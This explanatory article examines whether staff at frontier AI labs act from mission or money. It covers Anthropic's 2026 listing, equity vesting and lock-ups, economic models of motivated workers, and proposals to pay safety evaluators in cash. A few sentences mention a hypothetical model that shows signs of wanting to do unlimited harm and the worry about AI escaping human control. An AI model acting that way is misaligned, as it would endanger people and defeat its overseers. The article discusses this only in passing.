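# Mission and money as motives of staff at frontier AI labs

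## How lab staff are paid, and the decisions in dispute

Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable general AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Many of their employees say they work there because of what AI could do to the world. Safety staff, whose job is to find, measure or reduce the dangers of AI models, say it most often. These employees are also among the best paid anywhere, and much of their pay comes as equity, meaning shares in the employer or rights to shares. Observers disagree about whether they act mainly for the mission or for the money. This matters outside the labs because staff often learn of a danger before regulators or the public do, and they can lose a great deal by speaking up.

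Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at an offering price of $83 a share. At that price, its roughly 5,300 employees held about $232 billion between them, or $44 million each on average, as Fore reported in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…* (2026). Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document in which it offered the shares, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

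### What the average leaves out

The $44 million is an average that doesn't describe any actual employee. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) shows the calculation. Employees held options on 1,774 million shares, plus 1,027 million restricted stock units, which are promises of a share once the employee has worked long enough. Multiplying the total by $83 a share and dividing by 5,300 employees gives $43.9 million. More than a third of that, about $16 million, comes from stock units that employees had not yet earned. The figure also doesn't subtract tax or the price of using the options, which averages $2.91 a share, or about $5.2 billion in all. It would be higher if it included any shares that staff already owned outright.

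The prospectus gives no breakdown by employee, so the distribution can only be estimated. *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A.* (Fore, 2026) reports that Hill, a private-markets investment firm, estimated that 598 employees other than the founders held $100 million or more. CNBC's count was lower, at 400 or more. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites Hill's estimate that up to 2,800 employees held over $10 million. If Hill's estimates are roughly right, the median employee held around $10 million at most, less than a quarter of the mean, and about a ninth of the staff together held $60 billion or more.

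Claims about what "Anthropic's wealthy staff" will do apply mainly to early employees, and much less to a safety researcher who arrived in the summer of 2026. The people with the largest stakes also tend to have joined when nobody could count on the equity being worth much, so the size of someone's fortune today is weak evidence about why they took the job.

The fortunes also move fast. The shares opened at $111.50, closed their first day at $97.17 and had slipped to $87.64 by 23 November, as Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, records. A week later they stood at about $105, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*. On the same arithmetic as before, that one week added roughly $9 million to the average stake. (Totals above $400 billion, which appeared in headlines after the first day, include the seven co-founders.)

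### From grant to first sale

Mira, a hypothetical safety researcher, joins a private lab on a salary of $400,000. The lab also grants her 200,000 restricted stock units when investors value a share at $10, so her offer letter shows $2 million of equity.

She does not own any of the grant yet. It vests, or becomes hers, over four years. Nothing vests in the first twelve months, a waiting period called a cliff, so if she resigns in month eleven, she leaves with only her salary. At the end of the first year she receives a quarter of the grant, 50,000 shares, and after that 12,500 every three months.

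After two years Mira owns 100,000 vested shares but has nowhere to sell them, because a private company's shares do not trade on an exchange and the company usually restricts private sales. She lacks liquidity, the ability to turn shares into cash. The lab then arranges a tender offer, in which staff may sell some of their shares to investors. This one lets them sell up to a fifth of their vested shares at $30 each, so Mira could sell 20,000 shares for $600,000. She declines because she expects the lab to list on the stock market at a higher price.

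Six months later the lab goes public at $60 a share. By then 125,000 of her shares have vested and 75,000 have not. She can't yet sell most of her vested shares because of a lock-up, a period after a listing when insider sales are restricted to keep a rush of selling from sinking the price. The terms let her sell a tenth of her vested shares on the first day. She sells them for $750,000 before tax, her first money from equity after two and a half years of work.

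Of her remaining shares, 112,500 have vested. They are worth $6.75 million, and she keeps them even if she resigns tomorrow. The other 75,000, worth $4.5 million, become hers only if she works another eighteen months, so she would lose them by quitting now. A scandal that cut the share price by a tenth would cost her about $1.1 million on paper, and she would still bear the loss on her vested shares if she quit. An employee can thus be free to leave and still have a strong financial reason not to damage the company until she sells her shares.

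Early employees of start-ups often receive options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Someone with options at Anthropic's average price of $2.91 gains about $80 on each when the share trades at $83. But the holder has to come up with the money to buy the shares, and people who leave a private company often have only a few months to do so.

### Where each lab stood in late 2026

Anthropic's staff are in roughly Mira's position. The terms below come from Fore, Canelakes and MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

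| When | What insiders may sell |
| --- | --- |
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 10% of their stock for employees other than founders; at most 315 million shares, counting former staff, consultants, officers and non-founder directors |
| After the results for 2026 | A further 35% of those employees' stock |
| By 17 May 2027 (180 days), or sooner after first-quarter results | The rest, for most holders |
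| By 18 November 2027 (365 days), or sooner after third-quarter results | The co-founders' shares, with a portion free around day 180 |

Lock-ups on other blocks of shares end on fixed dates between 15 December and 2 February. These blocks include a class of stock that Anthropic issues mainly to business partners, so the dates are a poor guide to when staff can sell. Staff cannot sell unvested units even after a lock-up ends.

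OpenAI is still private, so its staff depend mostly on sales arranged by the company to turn their shares into cash. These sales grew from $1.5 billion in 2024 to $6.6 billion in October 2025, at a company valuation of $500 billion, and about $7 billion in August 2026, at $852 billion (金融界, 2026, *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元*). In August OpenAI bought the shares itself instead of bringing in outside investors. *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés* (Rahmoune, 2026) also reports the purchase. By November investors reportedly valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), so staff who sold in August missed a rise of nearly half. Earlier in the year, Anthropic employees sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion of shares that investors had reportedly wanted to buy. One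 explanation in 金融界 is that some may have held on to their shares because they expected a better price after Anthropic's listing.

The timing of OpenAI's own listing keeps changing. The company filed confidentially with the US regulator in June (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff it would list in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina (2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In September the chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing, citing unfinished safety and alignment work and calling it an "ill-advised moment" (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). On 18 November, the day Anthropic set its price, Altman repeated that OpenAI would list at some point but again gave no date (东方财富网, 2026, *Anthropic上市前夕 奥特曼重申OpenAI上市计划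 此前曾因安全考量暂缓*).

Putting off the listing may reflect a choice to place safety ahead of staff's ability to sell their shares, but there were also ordinary business reasons to wait. Dina also reported that Anthropic was overtaking OpenAI on revenue and that OpenAI's losses were widening. When both motives favor the same action, an outsider can't tell from the action which one was at work. The same problem arises with nearly everything lab staff do.

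Google DeepMind and Meta pay staff in publicly traded stock, so staff don't need a tender offer to sell. They can usually sell soon after each batch vests, except when company rules forbid trading. Staff wealth also depends less on AI, because Alphabet (DeepMind's owner) and Meta both earn most of their revenue from advertising. A DeepMind researcher who delays a model launch probably hurts their own savings less than an Anthropic researcher who does the same.

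Reliable figures are scarcer for individual pay than for company valuations. The Wall Street Journal, using numbers OpenAI had shown investors, put the company's stock-based pay at about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. In December of that year, OpenAI told staff that new hires would no longer wait six months for their first shares to vest, which reduces what they lose by leaving early. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered members of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a very small number of senior people got packages that large, and that the packages were not simple signing bonuses. OpenAI's valuation has more than doubled since these 2025 figures, so equity granted then is probably worth much more now.

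### Four decisions

Lab employees make at least four kinds of decision, and money affects each differently, though people who argue about lab staff often talk as if each person had one motive.

One disputed decision is which job to take. The employee compares an offer with the outside option, the best alternative open to them. For a sought-after researcher, that is often a job at another rich lab, so choosing the lab with the better safety record may mean giving up little pay. Fore reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the firms they turned down that this was why. His account is useful evidence, but as their employer he has a reason to believe it, and he does not say how much pay the recruits gave up.

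Deciding whether to stay is different from deciding whether to join, because a current employee has unvested equity to lose by leaving. Mira had no such equity to lose on the day she joined.

Staff also decide whether to object to something their employer does, whether through an awkward question in a meeting, a refusal to do a piece of work, or a public letter. They may lose a career or some friendships, and in the worst case the objection lowers the share price for them and every colleague. Anthropic gives its employees a limited formal voice through a special class of stock that carries votes only on certain matters and has no economic rights.

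The last disputed decision is what to believe about the danger of AI. No employer pays for a belief directly, but pay can influence it indirectly, such as through what a person would like to be true or whom they spend their days with. The belief affects the other decisions, since a researcher who decides the risk is small has little left to object to.

The same person may well weigh mission and money differently in different decisions. Someone might turn down a higher salary to work on safety, stay a year longer than they think right because a large grant is about to vest, and sign a protest letter during that year. Calling this person "mission-driven" or "in it for the money" would explain only some of these choices.

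### What staff mean by the mission

A mission is a goal other than profit that an organisation says it serves. At frontier labs, the mission is mainly to make advanced AI turn out well for humanity, but employees who share it may want different things. Some want to prevent a catastrophe. Some want powerful AI soon, and want their own lab or country to build it before a worse one does. Others want to do great science, and a frontier lab has the computers for it.

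One person can hold more than one of these aims. In the post Fore describes, Amodei urges rivals to take safety more seriously, but calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

How much an employee's behavior reveals about their motives depends on their mission. If the mission is to build powerful AI first, what serves it usually also raises the share price, so long hours and loyalty fit either motive. If the mission is to prevent a catastrophe, it sometimes conflicts with financial interest, for instance when a safety test result is a reason to delay a profitable model. Those conflicts are rarer, but what the employee does in them is much stronger evidence of motive.

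### Two claims and four views

People in this debate often conflate the claim that concern about AI makes money secondary for those who feel it now with the claim that money later weakens that concern. Both could be true of the same person, who might accept a pay cut in 2021 out of real alarm and feel much calmer by 2026 with $50 million in shares. Evidence of early sacrifice therefore does not refute the second claim, which assumes some concern at the start. An employee becoming calmer does not prove it either, since people also change their minds because of what they learn.

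Four views follow from different answers.

- Concern comes first: people who think AI could be catastrophic treat pay as secondary, and act on the concern even when it costs them.
- Equity governs: whatever staff believe, stakes this large decide whether they stay and whether they speak up.
- Pay erodes concern: years of high pay and a rising share price make the danger look smaller to people who began by fearing it.
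- Wealth frees people to act: once staff have enough cash to need no employer, they can quit, object or give money to the cause at little personal risk.

Some of these views can be true together. Equity might determine what Mira does until the lock-up ends, and wealth might free her afterwards. The last two views conflict most sharply because both are about people who are already rich. According to one, they will care less about the danger, and according to the other, they will do more about it.

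## The view that concern about AI comes first

People who believe that AI could kill everyone they know have an unusual reason to prefer one job to another, and on the concern-first view they act on it. They go where they think they can do the most about the danger, and leave if they come to think they were wrong. They let vesting dates and tender offers decide only when two options look about equally useful.

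Staff don't have to be unusually selfless for this view to hold. A researcher who can choose among several rich labs may give up only a tenth million dollars by choosing for the mission, and that million would change their life much less than the first did. The reasoning is weaker when the alternative is a charity or a university, because then the first million is at stake too. It is also weaker for staff like Mira, who held valuable shares for two and a half years before selling any.

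### What people said when they joined

In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) explains why he left Google DeepMind for Anthropic after seven years. He studies how attackers can make AI models fail. He had also considered starting a security nonprofit, which several funders were interested in backing, and, more briefly, a university post. He chose Anthropic mainly because he could influence the design of powerful models before their release. He also thought he was better at technical work than at advising others, and he could leave a company after two months without wasting a donor's money. He doesn't mention pay. He left DeepMind because its leadership had made it harder to publish research on security flaws, which he thinks should be open by default.

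The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave, after almost seven years studying AI risk at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that working at Anthropic "might be the best way I can help" the arrival of advanced AI go well, though he put the chance that companies like it destroy humanity's future at 10% or more. He also thinks that no lab has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He justifies joining on the grounds that Anthropic is unusually likely to do certain useful things, such as sharing evidence of dangerous model behavior and supporting regulation. He adds that his own job could do good even if the company as a whole did harm.

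Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who also moved to Anthropic, made the broader argument to the interviewer Robert Wiblin that, for many people, a job at an AI company is the best way to steer the technology. He listed 39 projects he would like to see. Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, one of its co-founders. The stake may well affect how he judges the company, but he would have had it without taking the job.

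Few people would say publicly that they had joined for the money, so statements like these should be discounted somewhat, though less where they reflect badly on the speaker. When a reader urged Carlsmith to refuse equity because it could bias his judgment of Anthropic's models, he replied that he would accept it for now. He said he might give much of it away, but that he also cared about his own security and freedom, helping his family and perhaps raising children. He planned to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable if he left or the shares fell. He believably presents money as a secondary concern, while admitting that it matters to him.

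In the same discussion, an Anthropic employee wrote that they hardly thought about the value of their equity when they argued for things that would cost the company money. Another commenter pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee accepted this, but thought that friends and a stable, high-status job biased them far more than the equity did.

Turning down money is better evidence of people's motives than their own explanations. In the summer of 2025, when Meta was offering some researchers packages reported at $100 million, Amodei said that many Anthropic staff had refused and that some "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". Anthropic did not raise anyone's pay in response. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg's $100 million* (Burleigh, 2025) reports him saying that Meta was trying to buy alignment with a mission,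 which "cannot be bought". In an interview transcribed as *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, his co-founder Benjamin Mann said that the best case at Meta was making money, while the best case at Anthropic was affecting the future of humanity.

The refusals could also have a financial explanation. Burleigh put Anthropic's value at $61.5 billion. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that a year later the company was aiming to list at $2 trillion, more than thirty times as much. Ignoring new shares issued in between, a stake of a little over $3 million would have grown to $100 million. Nobody could have counted on growth that large, but staff who expected the company to grow fast had a selfish reason to stay.

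Retention figures are also hard to interpret. Of the employees hired in the previous two years, Anthropic had kept 80%, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. Meta's last place is evidence against the view that high offers are enough to keep people. But DeepMind belongs to an advertising company and came within two percentage points of Anthropic, so retention doesn't closely track the prominence of a lab's mission either.

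### What an employer must pay someone who cares

Whether high salaries are evidence against the concern-first view depends on what an employer has to pay a worker who cares about the result. Economists had studied that question long before AI researchers received offers of $100 million. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, Besley and Ghatak (2005) were thinking mainly of schools, charities and public agencies, but they note that their reasoning can also apply to a for-profit firm with a social purpose.

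In their model, an employer hires one worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker chooses an effort level, *e*, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of success. Effort costs the worker *e*²/2, so each increase in effort is harder than the last. The employer sees the outcome but not the effort, so it offers a fixed wage plus a bonus, *b*, for success. Success is worth π to the employer and, apart from pay, θ to the worker. A worker with θ = 0 works only for money, and economists call one with θ above zero a motivated agent.

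Leaving the fixed wage aside, the worker expects to gain *e*(*b* + θ) − *e*²/2. This is largest where the benefit of a little more effort, *b* + θ, equals its extra cost, which is *e*. So the worker chooses

*e* = *b* + θ

as long as the sum stays below 1. A bonus and a concern for the result have the same effect on effort, and the employer pays only for the bonus.

The employer can work out how the worker will respond. It keeps π − *b* when the project succeeds, so before the fixed wage it expects (*b* + θ)(π − *b*). A larger bonus makes success likelier but leaves the employer less of the proceeds. The best compromise is

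*b* = (π − θ)/2

or no bonus at all if the worker values success more than the employer does. The fixed wage buys no effort, so the employer sets it as low as possible.

If π = 0.6, which could be read as $600,000, and the fixed wage is zero, a worker with θ = 0 gets a bonus of 0.3 and exerts effort of 0.3. A motivated worker with θ = 0.3 gets half that bonus, 0.15, but exerts effort of 0.45 and so succeeds 50% more often. The employer's expected profit is about 0.20 with the motivated worker, more than double the 0.09 with the other.

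This is the familiar picture of the underpaid idealist, but it holds only while the worker's outside option is poor. With no fixed wage, that option must be worth no more than (π + θ)²/8, which is 0.045 for the worker without motivation and about 0.10 for the motivated one.

### What happens when rivals bid

Now suppose that ordinary commercial firms are short of staff. Success is worth 0.6 to them as well, and they bid against each other until the bonus reaches the full 0.6. A worker who accepts exerts effort of 0.6. The expected bonus is 0.36, and subtracting 0.18 for the burden of the effort leaves the worker 0.18 ahead. Both workers now have an outside option worth 0.18, because the motivated worker would get no satisfaction from a commercial firm's success.

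A worker who chooses the effort *e* that is best for them gets a net payoff of *e*²/2. To match an outside option of 0.18, the employer must induce an effort of 0.6, so the bonus and θ must add up to 0.6. The worker without motivation needs a bonus of 0.6, while the motivated worker needs 0.3.

| Situation | θ | Bonus | Effort | Expected bonus | Employer's expected profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
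| Weak outside option | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Weak outside option | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Commercial rivals bid | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Commercial rivals bid | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| A rival with the same mission bids | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0 |

Competition has doubled the motivated worker's bonus without changing how much they care. They now get the same bonus that the purely commercial worker got in the slack market. A large pay package is mostly evidence of how hard other employers are bidding. Better evidence of motive is the mission discount, which is the difference between what people accept and what they could get elsewhere for the same work.

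When Amodei worried in August 2026 that new hires were coming for the money, critics online replied that his company, Anthropic, pays the most, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries*. This is a stronger objection than high pay in general, because if a lab with a mission pays more than its rivals, its staff do not seem to be accepting lower pay to work on that mission.

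The last row of the table suggests a possible answer. Besley and Ghatak assume that there are exactly as many employers with each mission as workers who share it, so they do not study two employers with the same mission bidding for one worker, but their formulas show what would happen. Success is worth 0.6 to each employer, so each can offer a bonus of up to 0.6. The worker cares about the mission equally at either employer, so the discount disappears. The motivated worker exerts effort of 0.9 and expects to earn 0.54, which is 50% more than the worker who only wants money. Staff who cared just as much throughout may have accepted a discount when only one lab offered a certain kind of safety work, then no longer had to when a second lab opened a similar team.

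### Why people with the same mission end up together

Motivated workers may also care about different things. Besley and Ghatak allow for two missions, each with its own employers and supporters. Motivated workers get the full θ from success at an employer whose mission they share, less at an employer with the other mission, and none at a commercial firm. An arrangement is stable if no worker and employer could both gain by leaving their current partners for each other. Besley and Ghatak prove that any stable arrangement has mission sorting, meaning that every motivated worker is matched with an employer who has the same mission.

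To see why, suppose the motivated worker in the example above gets θ = 0.3 at a lab that puts safety first but only 0.1 at a lab devoted to scientific discovery. If the worker's outside option is worth 0.18, the science lab has to pay a bonus of 0.5 and expects a profit of 0.06. The safety lab has to pay a bonus of only 0.3 and expects a profit of 0.18. It can offer the worker a somewhat better deal than the science lab does and still expect a larger profit, so the worker moves.

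Anthropic's founding roughly fits this view. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and that a group of his colleagues there became his co-founders. They could hardly have known in 2020 how much money the company would make them, though a shared mission doesn't rule out ambition, and founding a company can pay very well.

Employers can also bargain over the mission. In one of Besley and Ghatak's examples, the employer and the worker each have an ideal version of the mission and are worse off the further the actual mission is from it. The best contract sets the mission halfway between the two ideals. The employer gives up some of what it wants and in return gets a worker who tries harder for a smaller bonus.

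Both of the researchers who explained their moves at length had made deals like this. Carlini acknowledges that he received special treatment in the form of assurances about the safety work he could do. Carlsmith agreed to get Anthropic's approval for writing about his work there, but he could publish on everything else in his own name without it. Terms like these may matter a lot to a senior safety researcher, and comparisons of salary and equity leave them out.

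An employer that drifts from the mission its staff signed up for therefore gets less effort from them, or has to pay them more, until workers again sort themselves among employers by mission. Besley and Ghatak use this to explain why public agencies resist reforms that look efficient. They also suggest that a board of trustees can protect a mission from managers who might abandon it, which may be one reason for a lab to accept legal limits on its pursuit of profit. Carlini's departure from DeepMind fits the pattern closely. He had called the job a dream when he took it, but after the rules on publishing tightened, he left for a company whose rules he preferred.

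Besley and Ghatak's 2005 model treats motivation (θ) as fixed, but they later built one in which it changes over time. The view that pay erodes concern about AI depends on such a change.

### Workers who differ in ability as well

A lab doesn't know exactly how much an applicant cares, and it also wants the most able people it can get. In *Competition for Talent when Firms' Mission Matters*, Barigozzi and Burani (2019) model two employers, one with a mission and one without, competing for workers of high and low ability. Each worker gets an extra benefit, γ, from working for the mission employer, regardless of effort. The values of γ are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across workers. Neither employer can observe γ, so pay can depend on what people produce but not on how much they care.

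Workers choose the mission employer if their γ makes up the difference between the two offers. If the commercial firm's offer is better by 0.2, counting pay and the effort it demands, the four-fifths of workers with γ above 0.2 choose the mission employer. If the commercial firm then improves its offer by another 0.1, it attracts only those with γ between 0.2 and 0.3, who make up an eighth of the mission employer's staff. The others stay, and most of them still prefer the mission employer by a wide margin.

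This is the most precise version of the claim that money decides only close calls. A large grant about to vest temporarily improves the mission-driven employer's offer, which keeps people who are undecided about leaving but makes no difference to those who would have stayed anyway.

In Besley and Ghatak's model, by contrast, the employer can see how motivated each worker is. Once rivals bid strongly enough, it pays each worker just enough to stay, so each is almost indifferent between staying and leaving. Anthropic's pay system looks more like the case in which the employer can't see workers' motivation. Entrepreneur's *'We Don't Negotiate'* reports that the company assigns each new employee to a level with set compensation and does not negotiate. Staff who care most about the mission then get more than it would take to keep them, and some of them can refuse a call from Zuckerberg without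 comparing pay.

However, how many staff are close to switching between staying and leaving depends on how concern about AI varies among them. Barigozzi and Burani assume for convenience that it is spread evenly. If most people at a lab had just enough concern to stay, a modest grant or outside offer could change the decisions of half the company. Amodei's stories about refusals can't settle this, because they come from the people who were furthest from leaving.

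In the 2019 model, how ability affects pay depends on which employer earns more from an extra unit of a worker's effort, after subtracting whatever its mission makes it give up. A charity will often earn less. It then attracts relatively few of the ablest workers and always pays less than the commercial firm, partly because its staff make a sacrifice for the mission and partly because their average ability is lower. If a mission employer earns more than its rival, it attracts a larger share of the able workers than of the others. Its pay is then higher than the commercial firm's if the effect of ability outweighs the sacrifice, and lower if it doesn't. Competition for the ablest people pushes up salaries at both employers.

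A frontier lab with fast-growing revenue is probably closer to this second kind of employer than to a charity. So it could pay the highest salaries in its industry while its staff still earned less than they could elsewhere.

Barigozzi and Burani (2015), in *Competition and Screening with Motivated Workers*, reach a similar result by assuming that the benefit grows with a worker's own contribution, as it might for a researcher who wants to fix a particular safety problem themselves. If the two employers are equally productive, a motivated worker at the mission employer works harder and earns more than an equally able worker at the ordinary firm.

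In these models, mission-driven people can earn less than others, the same, or more. That answers one objection to the concern-first view, that lab staff earn too much to be sincere, but it also means that a low salary does not prove concern. An employer might pay little because its staff care, or because they are less able.

### How well the theory fits AI labs

Besley and Ghatak assume that everyone can see each employer's true mission. This is hard to tell at AI labs, since several of them claim to be building powerful AI for everyone's benefit. Zuckerberg published a mission for Meta's superintelligence team in the same summer that the company was making its enormous pay offers, as Entrepreneur noted. At the Council on Foreign Relations, the interviewer told Amodei that a cynic would dismiss Anthropic's talk of its mission as marketing.

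Applicants can investigate whether a lab is sincere, but it takes work. Carlini spent more than twenty hours talking to people at Anthropic, from the co-founders to junior researchers, and they consistently told him they cared about safety across the whole field. He still advised his readers never to trust a company completely. Amodei addresses staff every two weeks about his vision, and Fortune quotes him as saying that everyone has faith that everyone else "is working for the right reason". Colleagues have to rely on faith because they can't see each other's motives any better than employers can. If several labs look equally sincere from outside, researchers worried about AI will find it hard to choose between them on that basis and may choose by pay instead.

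Another difficulty is that staff who share a concern can disagree about what to do. Carlsmith thinks he is much more worried about AI escaping human control than the typical person at Anthropic, including its leaders, and might push harder for regulation. He is also wary of any argument for joining that depends on the company doing the right thing when that would cripple its business. He joined anyway. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), he said that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Nolan (2026) reported the resignation under the headline *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*.

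Concern could explain both decisions. That makes the view hard to refute, unless people write down in advance what would change their minds. Karnofsky has partly done this, in remarks to Wiblin that a commenter quoted under Carlsmith's post. He said he would want no part in developing a model that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would ask what a pause could achieve, and whether other companies would follow or dismiss it and carry on. An employee who reasoned this way could stay at a lab through some alarming test results for reasons unrelated to equity, but an outsider could not distinguish this from staying for the money.

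Carlsmith also set conditions for himself. He would leave if he concluded that working there was a mistake, and he would consider being kept from writing publicly as he wished a strong reason to leave. These commitments are useful because readers can later compare them with what he does, although he remains the judge of whether a condition has been met.

Some people who fear AI refuse to work at any frontier lab. They argue that labs speed up a dangerous race, so anyone who makes a lab stronger adds to the danger. They also argue that the world needs to restrain AI development, and that it is easier to push for this from outside the labs, which have every incentive to resist. Some also worry that safety researchers lead the public to trust a lab more than it deserves, or that Anthropic already employs too many of them.

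Carlsmith takes these arguments seriously and partly concedes several of them. He replies that a pause would have limited use unless somebody also learned to make AI safe, and that labs can support restraint by sharing evidence of danger. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he is less sure than he would like to be that the company does more good than harm.

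People who refuse to work at a lab because they fear AI are among the best evidence for the concern-first view, at least if they could have got an offer, because they gave up a fortune to act on that fear. Their absence also makes the motives of lab staff harder to judge. Nearly everyone who joins a lab out of concern has concluded that joining helps, which is also the more lucrative conclusion. They may have reached it on the merits, and perhaps most did. But the pay could have influenced them without their noticing, and nobody can observe what they would have believed if the nonprofits had been offering the equity. If Carlsmith had judged the arguments the other way, he would probably have stayed outside the labs, and no study of lab employees would have counted him.

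## The view that equity governs decisions whatever staff believe

People who think equity governs staff decisions can accept that a safety researcher joined a lab out of real concern and would have done so for half the pay. They argue that equity governs what the researcher decides later, when the researcher owns millions of dollars of the employer's shares and has to say whether a new model is ready for release.

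### The case for paying evaluators in cash

Adam Scholl, a critic of how the labs handle risk, points out that even the staff who decide whether a model is safe to build and release receive much of their pay in equity. The shares would probably fall if the company stopped building or releasing models, so almost everyone whose job is to warn of danger could lose a lot of money by doing so. Scholl proposes paying these people in cash instead.

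The argument applies even to staff who aren't greedy. Nobody can measure the risk from AI well, so tests rarely prove that a model is dangerous. Someone has to decide whether strange behavior was a warning or a quirk of the test, and honest people often settle doubtful questions in their own favor. For the same reason, a judge who owns shares in a party to a case has to step aside.

One commenter on Scholl's proposal argued that the conflict of interest could be useful. An evaluator who calls for a delay despite standing to lose millions from it is hard to dismiss. Colleagues may also respect a decision more when it comes from someone with the same pay package than from a separate group of inspectors. The commenter thought this was the strongest objection to the proposal but still preferred cash, because the conflict is useful only if evaluators have enough integrity to give a warning that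 would cost them money.

Another participant disagreed with the objection, arguing that a company should act on the best estimate of the risk, ideally under rules it wrote beforehand. What the person who made the estimate lost by making it shouldn't matter. The first commenter agreed, but did not expect labs to manage risk that well.

A sacrifice may also persuade colleagues more than it persuades the public. In the discussion under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader imagined an employee telling coworkers that a delay was right even though it would lower the value of everyone's equity, including their own. Outsiders can't easily tell what is in a lab's interest, and many already think labs talk about extinction because it is good for business. They would probably find an evaluator without shares more credible.

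### What a delay costs one employee

Dana, a hypothetical evaluator, owns $40 million of shares in a public lab, a little less than the average Anthropic employee's stake at the company's offering price. She thinks the next model should wait for more safety tests. If the delay cuts the share price by 30%, she loses $12 million. At Anthropic, a fall of that size from the offering price would cost employees a total of about $70 billion.

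However, Dana controls only whether she objects, and her objection may change nothing. If it makes the delay one percentage point more likely, then on average it costs her $120,000 of share value and achieves a hundredth of the delay's safety benefit. Her small influence reduces the loss and the gain in the same proportion, so it doesn't change which is bigger. But she faces the full annoyance of her manager and colleagues whether or not she succeeds. If she would pay $200,000 to avoid that, it deters her more than the expected loss of share value does.

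If the head of safety testing has the same stake, and their word makes the delay 50 percentage points more likely, they expect to lose $6 million and probably worry most about the share price. Equity should therefore matter most to people with power over a decision, while junior staff may worry more about damaging their careers. This favors Scholl's narrow proposal over paying everyone in cash, provided that the proposal covers the executives who make the final choice.

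Junior staff can gain influence by acting together. A Brookings commentary argues that because creating anything new takes many people, a small number of committed employees can affect how AI develops. If twenty junior staff together made the delay 50 percentage points more likely, none of them would face the manager's complaints alone. But each would also expect to lose $6 million if they held as much equity as Dana.

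A common reply is that no stake is worth having if everyone dies. Suppose Dana cares only about herself and would pay $10 million to remove a 1% risk of her own death. If the delay removed a 10% risk of everyone dying, it would be worth $100 million to her, far more than the $12 million she would lose. Even a selfish shareholder should therefore want the delay when the danger is that large and clear.

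Most decisions at a lab involve much smaller risks. Staff decide, for example, whether to release a model in March or May, or whether three failures in a hundred dangerous tests are too many. Suppose waiting until May would cut the share price by 2% and lower the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. Dana would lose $800,000 and, at the same rate as before, gain safety worth only $10,000 to her. Across the world's eight billion people, the delay would save 80,000 lives on average. Her financial interest conflicts most sharply with the mission in these ordinary choices, and a lab makes so many of them that the risks add up. They are also the choices where the evidence can most easily support either decision.

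Such sums probably overstate the pull of the money, since Dana would still have $39.2 million and her life would hardly change. Some staff plan to give away much of their equity, but this does not remove the conflict. An Anthropic employee who had pledged half their equity to charity admitted that the pledged money still biased them. The employee thought selling their own shares would barely reduce this bias, because colleagues would give far more to similar causes if the company did well.

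Anthropic's donation match strengthens this bias. The same employee said that the company adds three dollars for each dollar that relatively early staff donate, on up to half their equity. If Dana had those terms and pledged $20 million, and the match were made in shares, charities could expect $80 million. A 30% fall in the share price would cost them $24 million, so she would have a reason to protect the price even if she wanted nothing for herself.

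### Why staff might resist a pause

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks), describes how individual interests could stop a lab from pausing. A pause would leave the researchers who train its largest models without their projects and perhaps without jobs. They often have high status and long service, so they can rally colleagues. Rivals would gladly hire them, and they would take what they know to a lab that had not paused, which would defeat much of the purpose of pausing. A lab that expects this has a strong incentive never to pause. The essay compares the likely backlash to the staff revolt after OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023.

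The essay is mainly about stress, roles and status, and its proposals include early warning, new projects for affected researchers, paid leave, and agreements between companies to pause together. One commenter added that a pause would greatly reduce the value of equity, so labs should pay mostly in money that would keep its value. Another suggested that labs buy back shares they have already granted.

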